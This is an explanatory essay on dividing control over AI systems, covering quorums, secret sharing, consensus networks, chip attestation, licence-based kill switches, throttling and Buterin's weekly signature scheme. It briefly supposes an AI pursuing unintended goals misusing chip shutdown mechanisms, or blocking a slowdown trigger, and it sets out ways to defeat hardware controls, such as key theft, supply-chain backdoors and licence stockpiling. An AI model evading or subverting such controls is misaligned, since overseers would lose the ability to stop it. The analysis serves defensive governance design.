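# Distributing control over AI systems across consensus participants and hardware-based controls

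## What it means to split control over an AI system

Under shared control, no person, company or state can run, redirect or shut down an AI system alone. Usually one company trains a model, stores it, writes its rules and decides who may use it. Designs for shared control divide one or more of these powers among a few people with cryptographic keys, among the voting members of a network, or between a chip's owner and whoever must approve what the chip does. Many of these techniques are older than modern AI.

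Such designs respond to the worry that a capable AI could replace the many helpers a person needs to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased models, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and, with nobody checking, start using it for their own ends. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom can refuse or talk, but this one would need very few. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Both works rely on scenarios rather than actual cases. If Forethought is right, though, the most likely plotters are also the people best placed to choose who shares control of the system, which is a problem for anyone designing a safeguard.

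### What there is to control

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study of how governments might regulate AI through its chips, points out that running a copy takes much less computing power than training the original did. The copy may also lack the developer's safeguards. Companies guard against theft partly by requiring two people to approve access to the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described more than 100 security controls around its weights, including this two-party authorisation and limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store them. Weights are large files, so slowing the transfer gives the company more time to catch a thief. Two-party authorisation protects the company against one rogue employee,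 but it does not stop the company from acting alone.

Chips are another point of control. Whoever controls a large data centre can train a more dangerous model without telling anyone, or run thousands of copies of an existing model for their own purposes. An organisation that owns both the chips and the model's weights can do either without stealing anything.

A model also runs under rules: the conduct its developer trained into it, its standing instructions, and the filters on its inputs and outputs. Forethought's risk factors for a coup include an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, and AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An insider who can quietly change the rules could produce either without stealing the weights.

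Finally, somebody can update the system or switch it off. An update can replace the rules, and sometimes the safeguard that protects them, so anyone who can issue updates alone may also hold most of the other powers. An off switch can also be misused. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that malicious actors, or an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could use a mechanism for remotely disabling chips to attack computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and, in some settings, endangering lives.

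A design can divide one of these powers and leave the rest in one pair of hands.

### Nuclear locks and the two-person rule

The older model of split control comes from nuclear weapons. The US Energy Department's official definition, *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, describes a way of operating in which no one person has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. American missile silos enforced the rule physically. Launch crews had to turn two keys at nearly the same time, and Wellerstein notes in *Two-man rule* (2018) that the keys were too far apart for one person to reach both.

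The permissive action link is a separate device, a coded lock on the weapon. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Defense Department manual, lists it with two other features that have since appeared in proposals for AI chips: a command that disables critical parts of the warhead, and a protection system that can do the same when it detects tampering.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites these locks as a precedent for control by several parties because more than one authorised person must take part, though the manual's definition mentions only the code. The locks most clearly separate possession from authority. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied their history, writes that they were meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, and that allies were the original motivation. When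 the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third largest nuclear arsenal on its soil but no operational control over it, because the locks required Russian codes.

The two-person rule also does not apply to the American president, who can give a launch order alone. Two officers must agree to carry it out.

### Quorums

A quorum, written t-of-n, is a rule that requires approval from at least t of n key holders before an action can go ahead. The silo is 2-of-2, and a company that needs three of its five directors to sign a payment has a 3-of-5 quorum. Somebody must win over or rob t holders to misuse the quorum. The smallest group that can stop it from acting is called the blocking coalition, and it has n − t + 1 holders, because once that many refuse, at most t − 1 are left to approve.

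Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting each of five keys, and that success with one key makes success with another no likelier. The thief defeats a 3-of-5 quorum by getting three, four or five keys:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%, against 5% for a single key. Now suppose that each holder also has a 5% chance of being absent or unwilling when the others need a signature. Raising t makes theft harder and stoppages more common, at the same rate:

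| Rule | Keys a thief needs | Holders who can block | Chance that theft succeeds | Chance of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

All of these figures assume that the keys are independent. If three of the five keys are in one building that burglars breach with probability 5%, the 3-of-5 quorum is compromised with probability at least 5%, which is no better than a single key. Keeping just two keys in that building, with the other three elsewhere, still raises the risk from 0.12% to about 0.7%. Collusion, meaning secret coordination by participants whom the design assumes to act independently, invalidates the calculation in the same way, as does a shared employer or a government that can give orders to several holders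 at once. The values of t and n don't reveal these dependencies, because they are the same whether or not the keys are independent.

How high to set t is also a political dispute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility of AI chips that start a job only when all the designated parties, perhaps regulators, auditors and an international body, have signed it. This is an n-of-n rule, so any one party can block a job. According to the study, such a rule would make it harder for a lone actor to do something with enormous consequences for everyone else, but it would also give each party enormous power, including the power to block progress that all of them say they want. The study calls the scheme speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It also notes that the parties need to know what a training run involves before they can judge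 it, and the details may be trade secrets. It suggests research into whether zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, might help.

### Multisignatures and shared secrets

A multisignature is one of the two main cryptographic ways to enforce a quorum. It is an authorisation that is valid only when enough separate keys have signed it. Each holder signs a message, such as "run this job", with their own private key. A device or program then checks the signatures against the holders' public keys and counts the valid ones. The private keys are never combined. The weak point is the device or program that does the checking, because anyone who can alter it can bypass the quorum without the keys.

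Secret sharing means splitting a secret into pieces so that a set number of pieces recovers it and fewer reveal nothing. It suits cases where the thing to protect is itself a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and in general t points a curve of degree t − 1.

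Take a 3-of-5 scheme with the secret 7. A dealer picks two random numbers, here 6 and 2, and forms the polynomial

q(x) = 7 + 6x + 2x²

keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders, here 13. The value at x = 0 is the secret. The five holders receive the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 2, 1, 4, 11 and 9. Any three of them can recover the curve. For the first three holders the calculation comes down to

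secret = 3 × q(1) − 3 × q(2) + q(3) = 6 − 3 + 4 = 7

If only the first two holders cooperate, all they know is that the secret is 3 + q(3). The missing value q(3) could be anything from 0 to 12, and each possibility gives a different secret, so all thirteen candidates remain equally likely. More computing power would not help them. The scheme uses remainders because with ordinary whole numbers, two holders could learn something about the secret, such as whether it is odd or even.

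The dealer can issue new pieces from a fresh polynomial without changing the secret, so a thief cannot combine pieces collected last year with pieces from this year. The dealer can also give some people more pieces than others. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, any three executives can sign together, but the president holds three pieces and can sign alone. The threshold is still three, so knowing the threshold may not tell you much about who is in charge.

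The scheme is weakest when the key is used. The cheque-signing machine takes three cards, rebuilds the company's key, signs, and destroys the key. Whoever controls the machine while the key is assembled can copy it and sign without the quorum from then on. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, can avoid assembling the key at all. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the possible ways to share control of a whole model, though it would make the model run much more slowly.

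### Networks that vote

When control is split among five named key holders, someone has to choose them. Blockchain networks try to do without that person by letting anyone who meets the network's conditions become a validator. Validators check or score others' work and vote to decide the shared record, and their agreement is called consensus. An action such as a payment, or in principle an instruction to an AI system, takes effect once enough validators have accepted it.

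Open membership exposes a system to Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many participants to gain more seats, votes or access. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes a version in federated learning, a form of machine learning in which many devices train a common model on their own private data and send a server only their changes to the model. Under a method called secure aggregation, each device masks its changes, and the devices cooperate to remove the masks only from the combined total. The method assumes that the server is honest about who is taking part. A malicious server could invent any number of fake devices, and a real device would then be cooperating with the server without knowing it. Encryption does not prevent this, because it ensures that a message reaches the holder of a particular key but does not establish who that holder is.

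Many networks address the Sybil problem by basing voting weight on stake, the tokens a participant has locked in the network. An attacker gains no weight by splitting tokens among a thousand accounts, because the total stays the same. Their weight depends instead on how many tokens they can buy, borrow or steal.

Some members may also lie. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine when the faulty member may do anything, including telling different members different things. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group exchanging ordinary messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee agreement when f of them are faulty in this way.

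On a network with unpredictable delays, n members can tolerate f liars only if n is larger than 3f. Up to f members may never answer, so the others must be able to decide after hearing from n − f. But the silent members may be honest and slow, which would leave all f liars among those who answered. Any two groups of n − f members have at least n − 2f members in common. To keep the groups from reaching opposite decisions, that overlap must include at least one honest member, who will not vote both ways, so n − 2f must be larger than f. With four members and one liar, any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest. With only three members, two groups of two may share only the liar, who can vote differently in each.

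Digital signatures relax the limit when messages reliably arrive within a known time, but not over the open internet, where participants can't tell a late message from a missing one.

A network of 100 equal validators tolerates 33 faulty ones, needs 67 votes to act, and stalls if 34 refuse to vote. If those 34 can keep the honest validators from communicating with each other, they can also get two contradictory records accepted. Where votes are weighted by stake, the same fractions apply to tokens, and one person or a few people may hold 34% of them.

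### Trusting the chip

Every scheme above ends with a machine checking something, so the parties have to rely on whoever owns that machine. To reduce that reliance, they could use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to keep code and data private even from whoever has the machine. They could agree on a program, such as one that counts signatures and then releases a key, and run it there.

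The participants also need to know that the remote machine is running the program they agreed on. Remote attestation is a chip's signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running. In a typical design, the maker builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip loads software, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. A verifier then sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and the chip signs the number together with the hash. The verifier checks the chip's signature and the maker's signature on the certificate, then compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

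The chain of trust leads back to the chip maker. If the maker's signing key leaks, or a government compels the maker to use it, a fake chip can pass for a genuine one. Anyone who extracts the secret key from a genuine chip can sign false statements in that chip's name. Hardware capture means gaining control of a hardware-based safeguard through physical access, the supply chain, the maker or the signing keys. A quorum of ten states whose votes all pass through one company's chips must also trust that company.

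Attestation is in everyday use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. The report proposes building on such features to verify what AI chips are doing and to require operating licences, which are signed, expiring permissions that a chip needs to keep working. But Google is checking its own machines in its own buildings. CNAS says that commercial versions of the technology do not usually aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and in shared control that attacker may well be the owner. Reuel and colleagues add that independent testers have found numerous potential vulnerabilities in the trusted environments of ordinary processors, while those on AI chips were too new to have had much testing.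 They also report that most implementations did not protect work spread across many AI chips, which is how large models run.

### Who can act alone, and who can block

One question to ask about any of these designs is who can act alone. Answering it requires counting people and institutions instead of keys. Five keys held by one company's staff may amount to a single actor. The maker of the chip that counts the votes may be able to act alone without holding a key, and so may an engineer who can push an update to the chip.

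Splitting control also determines who can block a decision, and the effect of blocking depends on what the system does by default when the holders don't agree. In a 4-of-5 quorum, any two holders can block. If an AI system stops unless four of the five renew its permission, any two can shut it down by doing nothing. If it runs until four vote to stop it, any two can keep it running against the wishes of the other three.

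## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

A chip can enforce the rule that a system stops unless people keep renewing its permission. Several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on something like this. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found that four include kill switches for chips and three include licences enforced by firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. One proposal has both, so six of the eight have at least one.

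*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware and singles out the off-switch design in James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) as the most detailed. The design is meant for chips that end up where nobody trustworthy can shut them off. Cutting the power to a monitored data centre is simpler, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the reliable last resort, but inspectors can't do that to chips that smugglers have taken to a warehouse abroad.

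### The licence cycle

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block does some simple job that the chip constantly needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to its address. It does the job only while it has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The cycle then runs in this order:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, whoever holds the signing key.
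2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends the licence back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into its circuitry. If the licence is genuine and matches the nonce, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
4. Each operation that the block carries out lowers the allowance by one.
5. At zero the block halts the logic it controls, and the chip's results become faulty until a new licence arrives.

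The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Someone who takes the chip apart can read the public key but can't use it to sign a licence. A hostile network on the owner's side also does little harm to the scheme, because if a message is altered in transit, the block rejects the resulting licence.

The chip has to be off by default because nobody can reliably send a stop command to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. If it ran by default, its owner could keep it running by blocking the command. Petrie's design stops the chip unless it receives a fresh licence, so an owner who blocks messages also stops the chip. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving.

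This design burdens honest owners, who need a steady supply of licences. The allowance resets to zero at power-on, so a data centre recovering from a power cut needs new licences before it can do any work.

The allowance also limits operations rather than days. If the authoriser stops issuing licences, the chip can keep running until its allowance is used up, and an owner who ran it at a tenth of its speed could make one day's allowance last ten days. Short licences let the authoriser act quickly in an emergency, but Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users.

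### Whether the blocks fit

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. Engineers have built a compact one with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator can add as few as 70 more. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

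Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may not be enough. Payment cards and smartcards use a good deal of circuitry to hide their power use and detect interference, and Petrie's count leaves most of that out. But blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of the chip, so area is probably not the main obstacle. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into the layout without slowing the chip may be harder, and a bug in the blocks could halt legitimate work.

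A footnote in the paper estimates the chance that a new nonce matches one the authoriser has already licensed. It assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years, and gives a total of 36 × 10¹² past licences. Those factors multiply to about 3.65 × 10¹², a tenth as many. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance of a match is about 1 in 10²⁶, not 1 in 10²⁵. The correction does not change the conclusion that accidental repeats are negligible. A faulty or biased random number generator is a more realistic worry, and Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness to guard against it.

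The nonces also have to leave the data centre. At 16 bytes each, a thousand blocks send out 16 kilobytes per round, and ten thousand send 160 kilobytes. Petrie estimates roughly 10 kilobytes and concedes that sending this data may worry operators who keep their data centres off the internet. Their concern is reasonable, because random numbers look the same as encrypted secrets.

### What the redundancy is worth

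Defenders of computer systems usually have to win every time, while an attacker has to win once. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks reverse this, because an attacker has to defeat every one without damaging the logic next to it. Suppose an attacker is very good and defeats any given block with probability 99%, independently of the others. The chance of defeating all of 1,000 blocks is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

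or about 0.004%.

This works only if the attacker needs to get past every block. If the chip would still be useful with 20 blocks halted, the same attacker succeeds about 99.8% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacker must get past every block or only the majority. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that every path for data or computation runs through several blocks, so that an attacker can't route work around the ones that still function.

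The 0.004% figure also assumes that the copies fail independently, which is hard to believe of a thousand copies of one circuit. If there is a 1% chance that the circuit has a flaw that defeats every copy, the attack succeeds at least 1% of the time, more than 200 times as often. Adding another nine thousand copies would not bring the rate below 1%. Keeping several of a quorum's keys in one building creates the same problem.

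Petrie's answer is to put several different designs on the same chip:

| Type of block | How it recognises a valid licence | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Public key, random nonce | Signature on a fresh random number | A broken signature algorithm or predictable random numbers |
| Public key, counter | Signature on the block's ID and a running count | A broken signature algorithm or interference with the circuit that records the count |
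| Shared key | A code made with a secret key that the block and the authoriser both hold | Extraction of the key from the block, or theft of the authoriser's copy |
| Stored secret, no cryptography | The right values for a random selection of secret bits | Reading the bits from the block, or guessing after many licences have revealed them |

An attacker who broke the signature algorithm would still have to defeat the blocks that don't use it. However, blocks with a shared key or stored bits contain secrets, which the main design deliberately avoids. Each block therefore needs its own secret, so that extracting one doesn't unlock the rest. The design without cryptography also gets weaker with each licence. With 10,000 secret bits per block and 50 revealed by each monthly licence, Petrie estimates that after five years an attacker who had kept every licence would need about 2²⁵ guesses, or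 one year at a guess per second. This assumes an average selection of bits. Some selections would contain fewer unknown bits, so the real margin is smaller.

Using different algorithms matters more in hardware than in software, because an operator can update software if an algorithm is broken, but a chip with the algorithm in its circuitry is stuck with it. Large quantum computers could break the signature scheme in the main design, and the leading replacements rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Anthropic recently posted new quantum algorithms for some of those problems. The security firm Trail of Bits (2026) concluded that they give no practical attack but raise important questions about the theoretical security of lattice-based systems.

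Other attacks, such as disturbing a circuit so that it skips a check or altering the wiring, require physical access. Petrie proposes varying the timing between blocks, resetting the allowance when a sensor detects interference, and placing the security circuitry so close to the logic it controls that editing one risks ruining the other. These defences may not need to stop every attack. Ansari points out that even a state with a specialised laboratory would struggle to edit thousands of chips one at a time.

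The same state could attack much more effectively by compromising the supply chain. A backdoor added during design or manufacture would be present throughout a production run and could affect every type of block. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of chips had the backdoor, inspectors would need to take apart about 300 for a 95% chance that the sample included a backdoored chip. They would then have to recognise the backdoor among 80 billion transistors.

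### Whoever holds the signing keys

Somebody who steals the authoriser's private key can sign unlimited licences without attacking any chips, and every block with the matching public key will accept them. Even ten thousand blocks don't protect against this, because all of them are working correctly.

Destroying the key is also a powerful attack. If every copy were gone, nobody could issue another licence, and the chips would stop permanently as their allowances ran out. A lost connection can stop them temporarily in the same way. Petrie recommends hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key, together with encrypted backups in several places and separate keys for different batches of chips. The paper suggests using satellite links during a network failure, or carrying the nonces and licences on physical storage. Keeping backups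 conflicts somewhat with the advice on preventing theft, because each backup is another copy of the key that could be stolen.

Petrie also proposes requiring a quorum, for instance through a multisignature from independent parties. A 3-of-5 rule would protect against both the theft and the destruction of keys, as long as no more than two keys are affected.

With a deadman's switch, a blocking coalition can stop every chip by not signing. Requiring a quorum also makes a lost connection more likely to stop the chips, because three parties have to be reachable in every licence period instead of one. A quorum doesn't protect against collusion, or against a flaw that lets a block accept an invalid signature.

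The holders also can't tell what they are approving, because a nonce is a random number and contains no information about what the chip is computing. The footnote's assumptions imply two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, which is too many for officials to read. Each holder would therefore need a computer that signs automatically for every chip on an approved list, which means keeping the key on a machine that is always in use. In practice the holders would be voting on the list. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular model weights or approved workloads, which would give the holders something more meaningful to judge.

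The paper doesn't settle where signatures are counted, which affects whether members can be replaced. Each block could contain all five public keys and count the signatures itself. Nobody could then fake a quorum by breaking into a signing computer, but the membership would be permanent. If a state left the agreement or had its key stolen, that key would still count as a valid vote over every chip already sold. Alternatively, the five members could hold pieces of one joint key, and the block could check a single signature. The group could then change its members without touching the chips, but a block couldn't distinguish a joint decision from a signature made by someone who had copied the whole key.

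Multisignatures also don't suit the blocks that use a shared key or stored bits, since anyone with the authoriser's copy of those secrets can approve a licence. The parties could divide the secrets so that each controlled different blocks, but then any one of them might be able to stop the chip alone.

The choice of authoriser is outside the paper's scope, though Petrie mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as options. If the aim is shared control, I think this is the largest gap in the design, because the same circuitry could work just as well under a single government's control.

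O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider how to issue licences primarily a policy question, though they suggest that engineers could help by designing ways for several parties to issue them. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown if it gives one country that much leverage, and notes that nobody has worked out a distributed version in detail. Open questions include how to choose the signatories and what happens when one doesn't respond. Because each licence is for a particular block, the authoriser can also cut off one company and leave its competitors running. A signature shared by all chips would prevent this.

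### The earlier firmware licence

A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) had proposed a quicker and weaker version. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. The chip accepts the licence if the ID matches, the signature is valid and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence number, counts down the cycles and halts at zero. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about eight days at 1.41 gigahertz, the speed of Nvidia's older A100.

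A licence requirement needs no new circuitry if the chip already verifies its firmware, blocks the reinstallation of old versions, and has memory that the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all of these. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and deployment perhaps a year, compared with two to four years for new hardware. An update could also reach chips that customers already own, if they install it. Governments could require the update or make it a condition of buying more chips.

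Petrie suggests that two-thirds of an approved group of regulators might have to sign each licence. But anyone with the maker's firmware-signing key can release firmware that ignores licences, so the maker, a thief or a rogue employee could bypass the regulators. Hardwiring the licence checks into thousands of blocks on the chip prevents this firmware bypass, although the maker still controls the chip's design.

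Owners could also stockpile firmware licences and use them after regulators had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie would make owners prove they had used their old licences before getting more. The later design makes stockpiling harder because each licence has to match a nonce the block has generated.

### Slowing chips down by degrees

A chip without a fresh licence could slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which it falls to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July 2026 paper by Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton, proposes slowing AI work in particular through four controls on the chip's memory, each with several settings.

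Language models work in two phases, reading the prompt and then generating the answer, and the controls affect them differently. Shrinking the chip's main cache, where it keeps data it will soon need again, to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading by 80% and generation by only 3%. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly slowed generation by 80% and prompt reading by only 3%. The other two controls, at their strongest settings, also slowed prompt reading. Restricting the flow of data out of the cache slowed it by 66%, and restricting access to smaller memories near the processing cores slowed it by 63%.

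Most of the six non-AI programs the group tested lost far less speed. An operator who was unsure whether an AI system was dangerous could therefore slow it down while investigating, and leave much of the chip's other work alone. The slowest control needed about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect. The paper converts this to 50 milliseconds, but at the stated 1.41 gigahertz it is about 57 microseconds.

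An 80% slowdown still leaves a fifth of the output, so an owner could compensate with five times as many chips. At RAND's 1%, the owner would need a hundred times as many. The Princeton design also runs at full speed until a trigger arrives, so anyone who can block the trigger can prevent the slowdown. Ma and Forzani recognise that an AI model or a human adversary might try this, but they leave detection and the choice of who sends the trigger to other work. They also assume that even an adversary with physical access can't alter the chip's hardware. Petrie uses thousands of blocks in case an adversary can.

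A chip could combine the two ideas by slowing down instead of halting when its licence expires. A lost connection would then do less damage to honest owners, but a thief would get some use out of a stolen chip.

### What exists so far

Companies already sell hardware that needs a licence for full use. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* describes virtual GPUs, which are shares of a data-centre chip that behave like separate graphics processors. An unlicensed virtual GPU starts at full capability and gets worse over time, until it displays only three frames a second and can't run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing. According to NVIDIA's user guide, the first restrictions begin after 20 minutes when software enforces the licence. Starting at full capability makes sense for paying customers, because a licensing fault doesn't immediately stop their work,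 but it makes less sense for smuggled chips.

Intel tried something similar with On Demand, which let customers activate extra features on some of its server processors. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in commercial use, but TechSpot reported that Intel had abandoned the technology after archiving its public code in November 2025. Both products show that licensing can work technically, but they were built to collect fees, so they aren't evidence that a chip can resist a state or a well-funded smuggler who has it in a laboratory.

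The nearest thing to a working AI kill switch in this literature is a student project, Forzani's *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026). Forzani wrote the circuit in the code that engineers use to specify chips, added it to two open GPU designs, and verified that it accepted genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. The circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Unlike Petrie's main design, it is a single module with no redundancy, and it relies on a secret key stored on the chip. It also works only if a command gets through. Forzani tried hiding the command in ordinary-looking sentences, but statistical analysis could pick those sentences out.

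The throttling controls have run only on a simulated A100. Petrie's paper reports no prototype of the security blocks. Petrie and Peter Drotos have since posted a security-block architecture on GitHub, which Ma and Forzani cite. In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches as plausible ideas that still lack working prototypes, and rated cryptographic control by several parties one step lower, as speculative.

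Ansari quotes an estimate from the CNAS report that on-chip controls of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Chips sold before then would have no security blocks, so their owners could keep using them without a licence.

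## A weekly signature from three international bodies

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed putting a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided signatures every week. The same signatures would work on every machine in the world, so the signers could not use them to single out one owner, as they could with licences that name particular chips.

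The essay's title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", Buterin's programme to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. People in AI safety had objected that this would take too long if superintelligence was only a few years away. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism, and asked himself which regulations he would support if the risk was high and perhaps five years remained.

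Buterin preferred legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI, and would turn to hardware controls only if he became convinced that liability rules were too weak. He concedes, however, that lawsuits don't reach militaries, which he considers the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster.

The hardware would let the world cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Locked machines would stop completely, so the remaining 1–10% would be hardware outside the scheme, such as laptops and the machines of small countries that refused to join. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He offers no evidence for that ratio, and the year would be worth much less if governments spent it arguing.

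### One signature for every chip

Petrie's authoriser has to sign separately for every security block, whereas Buterin's signatures are device-independent. The signed message, such as "AI hardware may run in week 23", doesn't mention any chip, so three signatures a week would be enough for the whole world. Officials could meet to decide, and their keys could stay offline between meetings.

Because the signatures are device-independent, the bodies can't shut down only one company's hardware or exempt only one army's. If they sign, any owner can copy the signatures from any other owner. If they refuse, everyone's hardware stops.

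In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a pause button that could stop some chips and not others. Their authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a banned organisation. Under Buterin's scheme, a smuggled chip would run as well as any other. He would probably accept this, since he criticises export controls for assuming that one side can be trusted and the other can't, and would rather limit everyone equally.

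Device independence alone doesn't quite rule out favouritism, though. The three bodies could announce a pause but privately give their signatures to one army, which would have strong reasons to keep them secret. Buterin suggests an optional safeguard in which the chip also requires a short zero-knowledge proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain. The chip could check this proof without downloading the whole record. Anyone could use the published signatures, so the bodies couldn't exempt one army without exempting everyone. But if enough of the blockchain's validators secretly signed a false version of the record, a chip with no other view of the network might accept it.

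With shared signatures, a chip also needs a way to tell that a signature is old, a problem that Petrie's random numbers avoid. The chip could contain a clock that keeps time when unplugged and that its owner can't reset. Alternatively, each signature could carry a number and allow a week of work, and the chip could reject any number it had already passed. But if a chip had spent a year in storage, its owner could then run it during the pause using the 52 public signatures it had missed. Buterin doesn't specify a method. The clock looks necessary, but it gives an attacker with the chip in a laboratory another part to tamper with.

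### The cost of requiring all three

Suppose that each body independently fails to sign in 1% of weeks, perhaps because of a strike, a cyberattack or a dispute over its budget. All three sign in about 97% of weeks. The chance that they manage it for 52 weeks in a row is

0.99³ˣ⁵² = 0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.21

which leaves a 79% chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year. To bring that down to 5%, each body could miss only about one week in 58 years. Buterin writes that merely having the ability to pause would cause developers little harm, but that is true only if the bodies are extraordinarily punctual.

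With a 2-of-3 rule, the hardware stops only if at least two bodies fail in the same week:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance of a stoppage during the year falls to about 1.5%, but two bodies could keep the hardware running against the third's wishes. If the third were the only one without military ties, including it would achieve very little. Under the 3-of-3 rule, that body can start a pause alone.

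Longer-lasting signatures would preserve the veto. If each signature lasted two weeks and the bodies still signed weekly, a single missed week would not cause a stoppage, and the yearly chance of one would be about 4%. However, a deliberate pause could take an extra week to begin. The 4% also assumes that a failure one week doesn't make a failure the next week more likely, which is doubtful for a strike or a serious cyberattack.

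### Capture and blackmail

Somebody who captures one of the three bodies can stop the hardware, but would need all three to keep it running through a pause. Buterin's essay warns that central institutions are often the source of the risk they are supposed to manage. His examples include the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Nobody needed to capture the WHO for that to happen. Three bodies that consult the same experts could make the same mistake together, either stopping the hardware needlessly or letting it run when it should be paused.

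Blackmail is harder to deal with. A body that can stop most of the world's AI by withholding its signature can demand a lot in return for signing, as can a government that hosts or funds that body. Device independence helps somewhat, because the blackmailer can't single out a victim and would hurt its own allies too. A government with a large AI industry would therefore struggle to make the threat believable, but one with little AI to lose or a private stock of unlocked chips would not. Buterin offers no answer to this. The other two bodies could have the right to override a refusal after a month, but then a pause that only one body supported would also end after a month.

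### Harmless uses

If a hospital's scan-reading software and a dangerous training run both used industrial chips, a shutdown would stop both. Buterin can't exempt the hospital without giving up the all-or-nothing rule, which he values because exemptions tend to spread, especially to militaries. The three bodies might also wait too long to trigger a shutdown because it would disable hospital software.

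Other proposals for a pause try to be more selective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while preserving today's beneficial uses of AI. The coalition would need to track chips and verify how they were used. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among several data-centre controls, along with limits on the connections between chips and attempts to identify workloads from outside measurements. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour thresholds on computing power, and mention 10²⁵ operations as an example of the initial ceilings regulators discuss. They recognise that a developer might split a large training run into pieces that each stay below the limit.

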